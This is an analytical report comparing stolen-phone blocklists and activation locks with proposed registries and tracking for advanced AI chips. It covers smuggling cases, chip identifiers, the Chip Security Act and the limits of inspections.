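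The police sample is more troubling for Apple. If 91 of every 100 stolen phones had a lock and 75 reappeared abroad, at least 66 of those that reappeared were locked when stolen. This assumes the stolen phones were typical of British iPhones. It is also unclear what "reconnected" means. A locked phone has to contact Apple's servers before Apple can refuse to activate it, so some of the 75 may have come online without ever becoming usable.

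Thieves get round the lock by obtaining the owner's passcode, account password or cooperation. Some watch a person type a passcode in a bar and then steal the phone, which lets them change the account settings and remove the protection. Apple responded in 2024 with Stolen Device Protection, which requires a face or fingerprint scan for sensitive actions when the phone is away from familiar places. For the most critical changes, the user must wait an hour and scan again. The feature was active on over 55% of eligible British iPhones by June 2025. Other thieves send the victim a message that appears to come from Apple and asks for the account password, or they demand that the victim remove the phone from the account.

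The parts of a locked phone also still have value. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) claims that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the phone originally was. Since October 2024, Activation Lock has also covered some parts, so a repairer who fits one from a locked phone gets a warning. The part still works in another iPhone of the same model, but with some features impaired.

The size of the trade in stolen parts limits what any lock can achieve. Price estimated that 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide are broken up for parts. The police believed most stolen phones leaving London were sold whole. Davis told the committee that Apple had seen significant reuse of parts it believed to be stolen, and agreed to share the evidence. In its written submission later that month, Apple said only that the market "may be significant" and gave no figures.

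### Theft before and after the locks

Price told the committee that California had required manufacturers to switch locks on by default, and that crime fell by about half before the effect faded. He blamed the fading on the lack of a central body to keep the locks working, which his company wants governments to create. He gave no theft counts and said only that the law dated from "probably" six or seven years earlier. Even with accurate counts, he would have had to separate the law's effect from the effects of locks that manufacturers had already introduced, changes in policing, and changes in how many people carried smartphones.

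In February 2024, New York Mayor Eric Adams announced that phone robberies had increased. Thieves on mopeds had snatched phones and purses in a series of 64 thefts. Activation Lock had been introduced a decade earlier and had not ended phone robberies, but it may have kept their number lower than it would otherwise have been.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives more detailed figures for London, with totals for phone thefts and robberies in 2024, 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. In June, the police had separately published the change for January to May, so the figures for June to August can be worked out by subtraction.

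| Period | Offences a year earlier | Offences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 81,439 | 71,867 | −12% |
| January to May 2026 | about 32,500 | about 25,800 | −21% |
| June to August 2026 | about 16,600 | about 14,000 | −16% |

Apple strengthened its security worldwide during 2026, and the police announced this in June as part of an agreement with the company. Thefts had been falling since 2025, so Apple's change can't explain the whole fall. Thefts fell slightly more slowly in the three months from June than in the five months before. This doesn't show that the change failed, because it may have come into force before the announcement, and handlers may take months to notice that stolen phones no longer sell.

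Policing explains at least part of the decline. From January to May, thefts in Westminster fell by 45.8%, or about 4,500 offences, after the police concentrated on the area and the mayor paid for twice as many officers in the West End. Westminster accounted for two-thirds of London's decline. A worldwide change to iPhones should have reduced thefts in other boroughs too, but thefts there fell by only about 10%.

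Both sides had already linked an earlier fall in thefts to their own measures. In June 2025 Conway reported that thefts were down by about 15% in the first months of the financial year and attributed this to enforcement. At the same hearing, Davis suggested that Apple's lock on parts might be starting to have an effect. Malthouse offered a third explanation, that Londoners had learned not to take out their phones when leaving an Underground station.

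Police counts are also hard to compare with each other. August 2026 had fewer offences than any August since 2022, as the police said, but its 3,963 offences were 20% more than the 3,311 in August 2022. At the August 2022 rate, that whole year would have had about 40,000 offences, but GSMA cites a police figure from around that time of more than 90,000 phones stolen in London. The larger count must include other kinds of theft, so comparing it with the 2025 total would show a large fall that was mostly due to a change of definition.

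Comparing London with other cities could help separate Apple's effect from that of the police. Scates said that Paris, Madrid and Barcelona had similar levels of phone theft for their size. Apple's change would be the more likely cause if iPhone thefts also fell in those cities in 2026 without a comparable police campaign, while policing would be more likely if they fell only in London.

### Should Apple and Google refuse blocklisted phones?

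The cloud block that the police want from Apple and Google would let the companies enforce the blocklist worldwide. Unlike an activation lock, it would work even if the owner had not enabled any feature beforehand.

| | Operators' blocklist | Activation lock | Refusal by Apple or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | A report, and action by each operator | The lock being on before the theft | A report, and action by the company |
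| Where it works | On networks that use the list | Wherever someone sets up the phone | Wherever the phone uses the company's services |
| Ways round it | Export or a new IMEI | The owner's password or a flaw in the lock | A new IMEI or, on some phones, apps from other sources |

Apple already has the information it would need to block stolen phones. Davis said that when an iPhone is activated, Apple's servers check its IMEI and look for signs of fraud before deciding whether to let the activation proceed. He objected that the person asking for a block might not be the owner. He said more than 1,000 people a month impersonate Apple users to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Someone who could have a stranger's phone disabled would have a new way to extort the owner.

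The police had raised this worry with Vodafone, which told them it saw no significant abuse of blocking on British networks. The police also pointed out that a company can reverse a mistaken block, as a bank can restore a cancelled card. Vodafone's experience is reassuring but only partly relevant, because a block by Apple would follow the victim abroad and onto Wi-Fi. A blackmailer or an abusive partner could therefore do more harm with it than with a block by one country's operators. Requiring a police report would reduce the risk, and Davis said he was not opposed to acting on police reports.

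Google engineer Simon Wingrove raised a different objection. Google identifies people by their accounts and can already shut a thief out of the victim's account. He argued that the IMEI belongs to the operators and that the industry would have to agree before other companies used their list. Martin Wrigley, a committee member who had once built a stolen-phone system for the operator Orange, replied that Google could do both, since the two methods solve different problems. Closing the victim's account protects the victim's data, but if a thief gets past the lock and a buyer signs in with a new account, only a check on the device will identify the phone as stolen. The list belongs to GSMA, which had said four months earlier that phone makers should use it more, and the police said GSMA was happy to share the data.

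Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the security consultancy S-RM, thought that refusing cloud services would help but not transform the problem. She also questioned whether making phones less valuable would reduce theft at all, since gangs might steal more phones to make up the lost income. A gang that wants £30,000 needs 100 phones at £300 each, but 200 if the price falls to £150. On this argument, a partial block could increase theft, and only making phones almost worthless would deter organised thieves. The police, by contrast, expect theft to fall as stolen phones lose value. A lower price should at least put off casual thieves, who have no income target and can do something else.

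Price went further and proposed that Britain keep a central list of the IMEI of every imported phone, and that each phone arrive ready to be locked remotely unless its owner opted out. He acknowledged that no government had set up such a system and that it would not cover phones already in use. The system would also resemble the central kill switch that GSMA had warned against in 2014.

After the hearing, Apple wrote to the committee that it was "now considering how IMEI-blocking could be enacted". In October 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the home secretary that technology could prevent phone theft and asked whether she would press the companies to block stolen phones. In March 2026 a peer asked whether the government would legislate. The minister replied that the government wanted to reduce the value of stolen phones and that the police were working with the companies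 on technical solutions (Home Office, *Mobile Phones*, 2026).

The police and Apple announced their agreement in June 2026, after two and a half years of talks. They now routinely share the identifiers of stolen phones to see whether the phones reappear. The police said that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but published neither the number nor the size of the sample. The police credited Apple with a worldwide security change that makes stolen phones harder to reuse, but did not claim that Apple now refuses every IMEI on the blocklist. Samsung and Google were also making changes.

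The police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, also asked for a law requiring phone companies to publish figures on stolen phones and how many reconnect. Such figures would show whether the locks were working, which theft counts alone can't. He also wanted the Home Office to prepare minimum technical standards in case the companies didn't do enough. By October the police were reporting that better security had led more criminals to trick or threaten victims into giving up their passwords. They still wanted the government to consider legislation.

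## AI chip registries: the proposals and the record of smuggling

As of early December 2026, the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips but keeps no register of where the chips are or who holds them. Complete registries exist only as proposals. Nvidia has a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, but it covers only a small share of the chips in use. The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed.

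### What the proposals have in common

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* traces the idea of a chip registry to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald for enforcing export controls. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for governing AI through its hardware. They argued that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large AI clusters also use a lot of power, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Their list of possible measures included an international chip registry, though they disagreed about which measures were desirable.

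Under later proposals, the chipmaker would register each chip's identifier, and each seller would report the new owner and location. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, might go to a server manufacturer, then to a cloud company in Malaysia and, four years later, to a second-hand dealer. Inspectors could visit the Malaysian data center and compare the chips there with the register. The last owner would report the chip's destruction, and until then its registered owner should be able to produce it.

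The proposals differ in how much they would require of chip holders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners and data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are. It also considers registering data centers that have no AI chips but could later house them, perhaps those that use more than one megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

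*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more detailed register, which would begin at the factory and record each chip's past owners, its declared use and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Certified outside auditors would visit large facilities regularly, and there could also be surprise inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would penalise carelessness by making the last holder on record responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes tracking chips from fabrication to destruction and compares this to the way inspectors account for nuclear material.

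| Proposal | What goes on the register | What holders must report | How feasible its authors think it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Data-center AI chips, internationally | Left open in their outline of measures | Readiness varies among the measures they discuss |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chips and possibly data centers | Owner and location, updated at each sale | High, in under a year |
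| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | High-performance chips, from manufacture | Owner, location, declared use and transfers | Feasible, though the logistics are demanding |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | State-of-the-art chips | Each change of responsible holder | Random audits would probably be enough |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | State-of-the-art chips, from manufacture | Events from deployment to destruction | Near-term |

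The optimism about feasibility rests partly on the small number of factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities in 2023 that could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so a regulator could collect the first entry for every chip from a handful of companies. Later entries would be harder to collect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that companies make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. A regulator could probably build the database within a year, but it would depend on owners for later entries, and owners who smuggle chips would have a strong reason to lie.

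Audits are meant to catch those lies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that inspectors would not have to check every chip, because training a leading AI model takes a great many of them. At a single large site, a small random sample can be enough. If a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

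Random checks work less well if the cheating is concentrated in a few small companies. If ten of 1,000 registered owners have sold everything they bought, an inspector who visits 60 owners at random has about a 46% chance of reaching any of the ten. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on new companies with large purchases, which a register would help them find because it would show who had bought what and when.

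### The numbers already in the chips

A registry could use a numbering system that already exists. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes the Electronic Chip ID (ECID), which has been part of an industry standard since 2013. It typically records the batch of silicon wafers, the wafer within the batch and the chip's position on that wafer. The factory writes the ECID into the chip by blowing tiny fuses while testing the wafer, before the chip is packaged or shipped.

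An inspector can read the number without opening the chip's package by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board. A buyer can then compare the number with the markings on the package, which would expose a false label.

The number is hard to forge because nobody can restore a blown fuse. If an unblown fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, an attacker could change 0101 to 0111 but not to 0001. To write an arbitrary number, attackers would have to remove the packaging, rebuild the circuitry with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. A laboratory might still find traces of this. Blowing one more fuse could sometimes produce the number of a neighbouring chip, unless the number's format includes a check against this or the manufacturer locks the fuses after testing.

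Someone on site can read a chip's ECID, but the number alone does not prove the chip's identity to a remote verifier, because software between the chip and the verifier could report a false one. Remote proof requires hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a fresh challenge with a secret key.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, probably has a record of all these identifiers, though the blogger infers this from standard factory practice, without confirmation from TSMC. He worries that an insider working with smugglers could delete entries to hide that some chips exist. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. He reasons that someone with such access might also be able to alter production records.

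His remedy is for TSMC to publish a fingerprint of the record while keeping the record secret. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and even a slight change to the data gives a different string. TSMC would hash each chip's identifier, join the results in pairs, hash each pair and repeat until one string was left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last string is its root. A tree of 1,048,576 chips takes 20 rounds of pairing. Each time TSMC added a batch of chips, it would publish only the new root.

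If an employee later deleted one chip from the database, anyone who recalculated the tree would get a different root from the published one. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was in the record without showing the other identifiers. For the tree above, it would supply 20 strings, one for each round. An inspector would combine them with the chip's identifier and check whether the result matched the root. Web browsers already use this method to detect fraudulent security certificates.

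The proposal is inexpensive and would be worth adopting even if governments never built a registry, since it would preserve evidence for prosecutions. But it would protect only what TSMC had recorded on the day of publication. A chip left out before then would stay out, though the blogger considers such an omission far-fetched. The record would also cover only TSMC's own production, and would probably include chips that failed later tests. It would not show where a chip went after leaving the factory, which he calls the harder question.

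### What the smuggling cases show

In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. According to nacicankaya's summary, the smugglers used shell companies and falsified shipping documents.

A register based only on paperwork would probably not have stopped the smugglers. Their shell companies could have registered as owners and reported a false location, just as they falsified the shipping documents. Checking labels would not have helped either, because smuggled chips can carry genuine labels. An inspector who visited the declared address would have had a much better chance of detecting the smuggling, since the chips would have been missing. Electronic identifiers would have been most useful after a seizure, when investigators could have read each chip's number and looked up the last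 company registered as holding it. At present they have to work backwards through shipping and payment records.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet citing NBC News. The alleged value is nearly 16 times that of the December case, whose total also includes attempted exports.

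If the servers had an approved owner on paper, a register would have shown nothing wrong until someone visited. An inspector should then have found them missing, unless the smugglers had prepared for the visit, for example by filling the racks with dummy servers and attaching the labels from the real ones. This would fool an inspector who counted machines or copied down serial numbers, but not one who read the identifiers inside the chips, because the dummies would have either no AI chips or the wrong ones.

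Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based technology company, show a simpler way for an inspection to fail. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to investigate shipments to it. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see every box, Huang said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

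Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Nvidia could respond to a refusal by ending sales to Megaspeed, but it could not make the company open the boxes. A law that gave inspectors a right of entry would make such inspections compulsory.

| What the holder does | Paper register | Label check | Inspection | Electronic identifier |
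|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships chips abroad through a shell company | Lists the shell company as a lawful owner | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the chips missing | Links seized chips to the last declared owner |
| Keeps chips in boxes and moves them on later | Looks correct | Looks correct while the boxes are there | Works if the inspector can open the boxes and return later | Works once the inspector can reach the boards |
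| Puts genuine labels on dummy servers | Looks correct | Fooled | Fooled if the inspector only counts machines | Exposes the dummies |

No check in the table is enough alone. An electronic identifier is the strongest evidence of which chip an inspector is looking at, but the inspector also needs the register to find out where the chip is supposed to be, and a visit to confirm that it is there.

### How many chips are smuggled

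The two criminal cases allow only a rough estimate of how many chips were involved. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 each, $160 million would buy about 4,000 to 6,400 chips. If the whole $2.5 billion was spent on eight-chip servers priced at $300,000 to $400,000, it would buy about 50,000 to 67,000 chips. The actual number could be well outside that range, because prices vary and the total includes other technology.

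The two cases cannot be added together to get the number of chips that reached China, because some of the December shipments were only attempts and the March charges are unproven. The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard investigators look, as it does with reprogrammed phones. Huang admitted in the Senate that smuggling takes place but gave no figure.

A registry would allow a better, though imperfect, estimate of smuggling than arrests do, because the estimate would start from the number of chips made. If manufacturers had registered five million chips and inspectors could account for 4.8 million, the other 200,000 would need an explanation. Some would have failed or been scrapped without a report. On the other hand, inspectors might have counted some smuggled chips as present because a shell company had filed convincing papers.

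### The Chip Security Act and the rules in force

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exports of advanced AI chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The draft would allow three methods: facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips themselves (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

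These methods differ greatly in strength. A company attestation is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be, and the network broken up in December 2025 was willing to falsify documents. If the Commerce Department accepted attestations alone, the act would produce something close to a paper register. The signal-based method is a form of location verification that times a chip's replies to servers in known places to calculate the farthest it could be from them.

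The act covers chips shipped abroad, so its tracking requirement might never apply to chips that a smuggler bought inside the United States and described as something else on the customs form. A registry that started at the factory would at least have a record of those chips and their first buyer.

The act's prospects improved sharply on 3 December. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval leaders needed to add the act and two other export bills to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the final text. The Commerce Department would then have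 to implement its requirement.

Current export rules depend mainly on licences. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet certain conditions, but the exporter must report the transaction. These reports could supply data for a registry, although they cover a limited set of sales.

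The November rule also covers the renting of computing power, which a register of owners would miss. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in another country without possessing a chip, and the register would still show the correct owner and location. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical exports. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. To detect these arrangements through a registry, a government would need to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

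### The argument over tracking

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Three companies that support the bill, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. They develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit from the bill.

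Their argument has a little independent support. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the American server company International Computer Concepts, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get approval. But he called the new requirements "another hurdle" and said honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a further layer of compliance. His comments suggest that companies will accept tracking more readily if they get faster licences in return, though one seller's opinion can't settle how a tracking law would affect sales.

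The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also feared that the act would reduce the industry's exports. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately taken a different view, responding in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

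Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The company will also keep sending staff to customers' sites to confirm that products are still there.

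This largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible, but does less to answer the claim that it is untested. Most of those 100,000 chips presumably belong to customers who chose to use the tool, and a neocloud could leave it off any machines it planned to resell. Nvidia's announcement gives no results from attempts to deceive the tool. The 100,000 chips are also at most about 5% of one year's production, which is in the millions.

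Chips that stop reporting could be a warning sign, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that authorities would notice if a large number did. But according to Huang, new computers may stay in their boxes for months, and a chip without power can't report. A regulator would therefore need to know which chips should already be running, and the register could show this if it recorded delivery dates and owners' reports. Otherwise inspectors would spend much of their time investigating chips that are off only because building work is delayed.

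In the Senate, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia chips, but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He said diversion happens further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers have built the chips into systems for data centers and cloud companies, and that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

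Huang's description of the supply chain also supports a registry. Nvidia may have no contract with the company that finally receives its chips and no right to question it. If every seller had to report the next holder, no single company would need to follow the whole chain. The rule that makes the last recorded holder responsible would put pressure on the company best placed to know where the chips had gone. It would work poorly against a shell company with no assets, which could simply close, so the law would also have to punish sellers who didn't check their buyers.

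Huang also warned that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. A legal requirement for all American chipmakers would reduce this problem for Nvidia, because customers could no longer avoid tracking by switching to another American supplier. They could still switch to Chinese chips, so how much business American companies would lose depends on the quality and supply of those chips.

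A complete register would create a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI hardware could leak sensitive commercial and strategic information and concentrate power. A list of every advanced chip would show rivals how much computing power each company had, and would show a hostile government where the most important data centers were. Publishing only a fingerprint of the record, as in the proposal for TSMC, would let outsiders detect changes without seeing the list, but would not protect the list from someone who broke into the regulator's computers.

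### Chips that are already in use

A registry that began with new chips would leave out every chip already sold. A company could register its new chips, keep its older ones off the registry and use both. If it had 10,000 registered chips and 30,000 unregistered ones that were each a third as fast, its total computing power would be twice the registered amount. Combining old and new chips across several sites would waste some of this capacity, but the company would still have far more than it had declared.

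*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a reason to expect the problem to be manageable. Training across many sites is less efficient than training at one, so a developer who tries to hide this way needs more chips in total. The more chips the register covers, the harder it is to find enough unregistered ones. This argument depends on high coverage, which a new register would not have.

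*The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to find existing stockpiles of AI chips now, at home and abroad. For the next generation of chips, it proposes location tracking that owners can't switch off. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a smaller number of large data centers that governments can watch.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but only in monitored facilities. Existing data centers with the computing power of more than 10,000 H100s could be converted, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into approved sites. The plan would cover older hardware directly, but governments would first have to find the small clusters,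 including any whose owners wanted to hide them.

How much the objection matters depends on the registry's purpose. For export controls, old chips matter less each year as long as new ones are faster and manufacturers register all of them. If unregistered chips had the power of one million H100s, and registered production added the equivalent of three million a year, the unregistered share of computing power would fall to 25% after one year and about 14% after two. But the unregistered chips would still exist, and they could provide more than enough computing power to break an agreement that limits how much anyone may use to train a model.

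TSMC's archive probably contains the identifiers of chips made years before any registry, so it could help with this older stock. Governments could check the chips that owners declared against the archive, and the number of unmatched identifiers would be an upper limit on how many TSMC-made chips they had yet to find.

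## Which features of phone registers carry over to AI chips

No country has run a complete registry of AI chips, so any comparison with phones is partly inference. Researchers have studied how chips reach prohibited buyers, how to verify a chip's identity and how well the authorities follow up. They have written less about repairs, false alarms and corrupt entries in a chip registry, so conclusions about those subjects must rest mostly on experience with phone registries.

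### No victim and no network

Phone blocklists depend on reports from theft victims, who usually notice the theft quickly and want the phone back or disabled. When smugglers divert an AI chip, the seller has been paid and the buyer has the chip he ordered, so neither will report it.

Every resale of an AI chip is another opportunity for smuggling, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Companies further up the supply chain may never find out that a chip was smuggled. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up.

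The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, therefore has to look for diversion itself. Feldgoise lists BIS's methods as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give whistleblowers an incentive to report illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

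Whistleblowers can only partly replace victims as a source of reports. Nearly every phone theft has a victim who wants to report it, while a smuggling ring may include nobody willing to talk. But a warehouse worker who does talk can expose thousands of chips at once. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner (CNAS 2025). Failing to report a sale would then be an offence in itself, which investigators could prove without a victim's complaint.

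The lack of a checkpoint for AI chips is a bigger problem than the lack of a victim. A stolen phone is of limited use until it joins a mobile network, which obtains its IMEI when the phone tries to connect. India's register traced 62% of blocked phones this way. An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and a server, but nobody has to check its identity to provide them. A company can install diverted chips in its own building, keep them off the internet and use them for years.

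Very large data centers are hard to hide because of their power use, but smaller ones aren't. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that 101 separate clusters of 16 chips each, costing about $91 million in total, could supply as much training compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a checkpoint at customs, where officers would compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared chips. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds creates another checkpoint, but it applies to only one kind of customer, and a smuggler's buyer is unlikely to volunteer for tracking.

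A chip registry would resemble a phone allowlist, but no network would enforce it. In Pakistan, a new phone loses service if nobody registers it within 60 days, whereas an unregistered chip would keep working until an inspector found it.

Activation locks are a closer precedent for a checkpoint than blocklists, because they are built into the device and work in any country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a similar idea called offline licensing. Each chip would need a licence that is used up as the chip runs, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. A smuggled chip would then be worth little without new licences.

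An activation lock protects a phone's owner against a thief who doesn't know the password, but a company that resells its own chips can hand over the passwords, so the chipmaker or a government would have to control the lock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to find such remote control unacceptable. It also estimates that enforcement built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

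### What is easier with chips

A chip registry would be far smaller than a phone register. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, add up to about 20 million AI chips sold between 2022 and late 2025, about 9.5 million of them Nvidia's. That total leaves out later sales and, for some manufacturers, any sales before 2024. Even so, India alone had more than 35 times that many smartphones in mid-2025.

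Each chip is also worth much more than a phone. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's chips between $12,000 for the older A100 and $43,000 for the B300. At $37,000 each, 10,000 B200 chips in a data center would cost $370 million. If a thorough inspection cost $100,000, it would add about 0.03% to that. The same share of a $1,000 phone is about 27 cents, which is too little to pay for an inspection.

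High prices also give smugglers more to spend on cheating. The standard for testing GSM phones requires only that nobody can "economically" change an IMEI. A laboratory that spent $5 million on a way to copy chip identities would recover the money after 1,000 chips if copying added $5,000 to the price of each smuggled chip. Protection good enough for a phone may therefore be much too weak for an AI chip.

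Most AI chips belong to large companies that presumably keep good records of their equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could get most of its entries from these five companies, whereas phone registers depended on millions of travellers and shoppers who might never have heard of the rules.

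However, these five companies are among the least likely to sell chips to smugglers. A registry could cover most of the world's AI computing power but hardly any diverted chips, so the share of all chips on the registry would be a poor measure of how well it worked against smuggling.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If all were Nvidia's, they would be about 6% of the chips it sold in those years, based on Epoch AI's figures. Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from tens of thousands to one million.

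The small number of chip factories should help a registry more than anything else. Small workshops can assemble working phones and copy genuine IMEIs into them, but they could not make a fake accelerator that performs a real one's calculations. An inspector could test a suspected fake by timing it on a standard workload. Mass duplication of identifiers, as Bangladesh found in its phones, is therefore unlikely with AI chips.

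A registry would still need to check the factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections to confirm that production lines are not making unregistered AI chips. Knowing how many chips a factory made also doesn't reveal the real customer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If so, TSMC would have had accurate production records but a false idea of who was buying. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei also sold more than a million of its own AI chips in 2024 and 2025, which an American registry would probably leave out.

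### Problems that phones and chips share

Smugglers could copy chip labels, as phone thieves copied IMEIs, but they often don't need to. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors. He then shipped them to China. Every chip could have passed an identity check on the day of the inspection. London's phone exporters also seem to leave most IMEIs unchanged.

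A phone repairer can write an old IMEI into a new part, but can't easily do the same with a number fused into an AI chip. With chips, the risk is that owners will report working ones as broken and sell them. A company with 100,000 chips that usually writes off 3,000 a year could report 3,500 and sell the extra 500, and the registry would show only a slightly bad year. The regulator could prevent this by having someone read each chip's electronic number before the chip is destroyed, or by requiring owners to return failed chips to the manufacturer. It should also register chips individually, because a server's serial number stays the same when a technician replaces the chips inside it.

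Regulators setting up a registry are tempted to offer an amnesty for hardware already in use. India and Pakistan both let existing phones with cloned IMEIs keep working, and Pakistan's amnesty also let dealers register smuggled phones. A chip registry that accepted every declaration in its first year could likewise give smuggled chips clean records. The regulator could compare each late declaration with the manufacturer's record of the first sale and ask the owner to document the sales in between. Some honest owners will have lost the paperwork, so their entries might need a separate status until an inspector has visited.

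Phones stolen in London work in Algeria because operators there don't use the British blocklist. China has even less reason to enforce an American chip registry. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, finds that restricted chips are still reaching China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

For chips, though, enforcement in transit countries can partly make up for a lack of cooperation from the destination country. A chip registry could work without China's help if Malaysia and Singapore admitted inspectors and prosecuted owners whose chips had disappeared. Smugglers would then look for other routes, but setting up each one would take time and new contacts.

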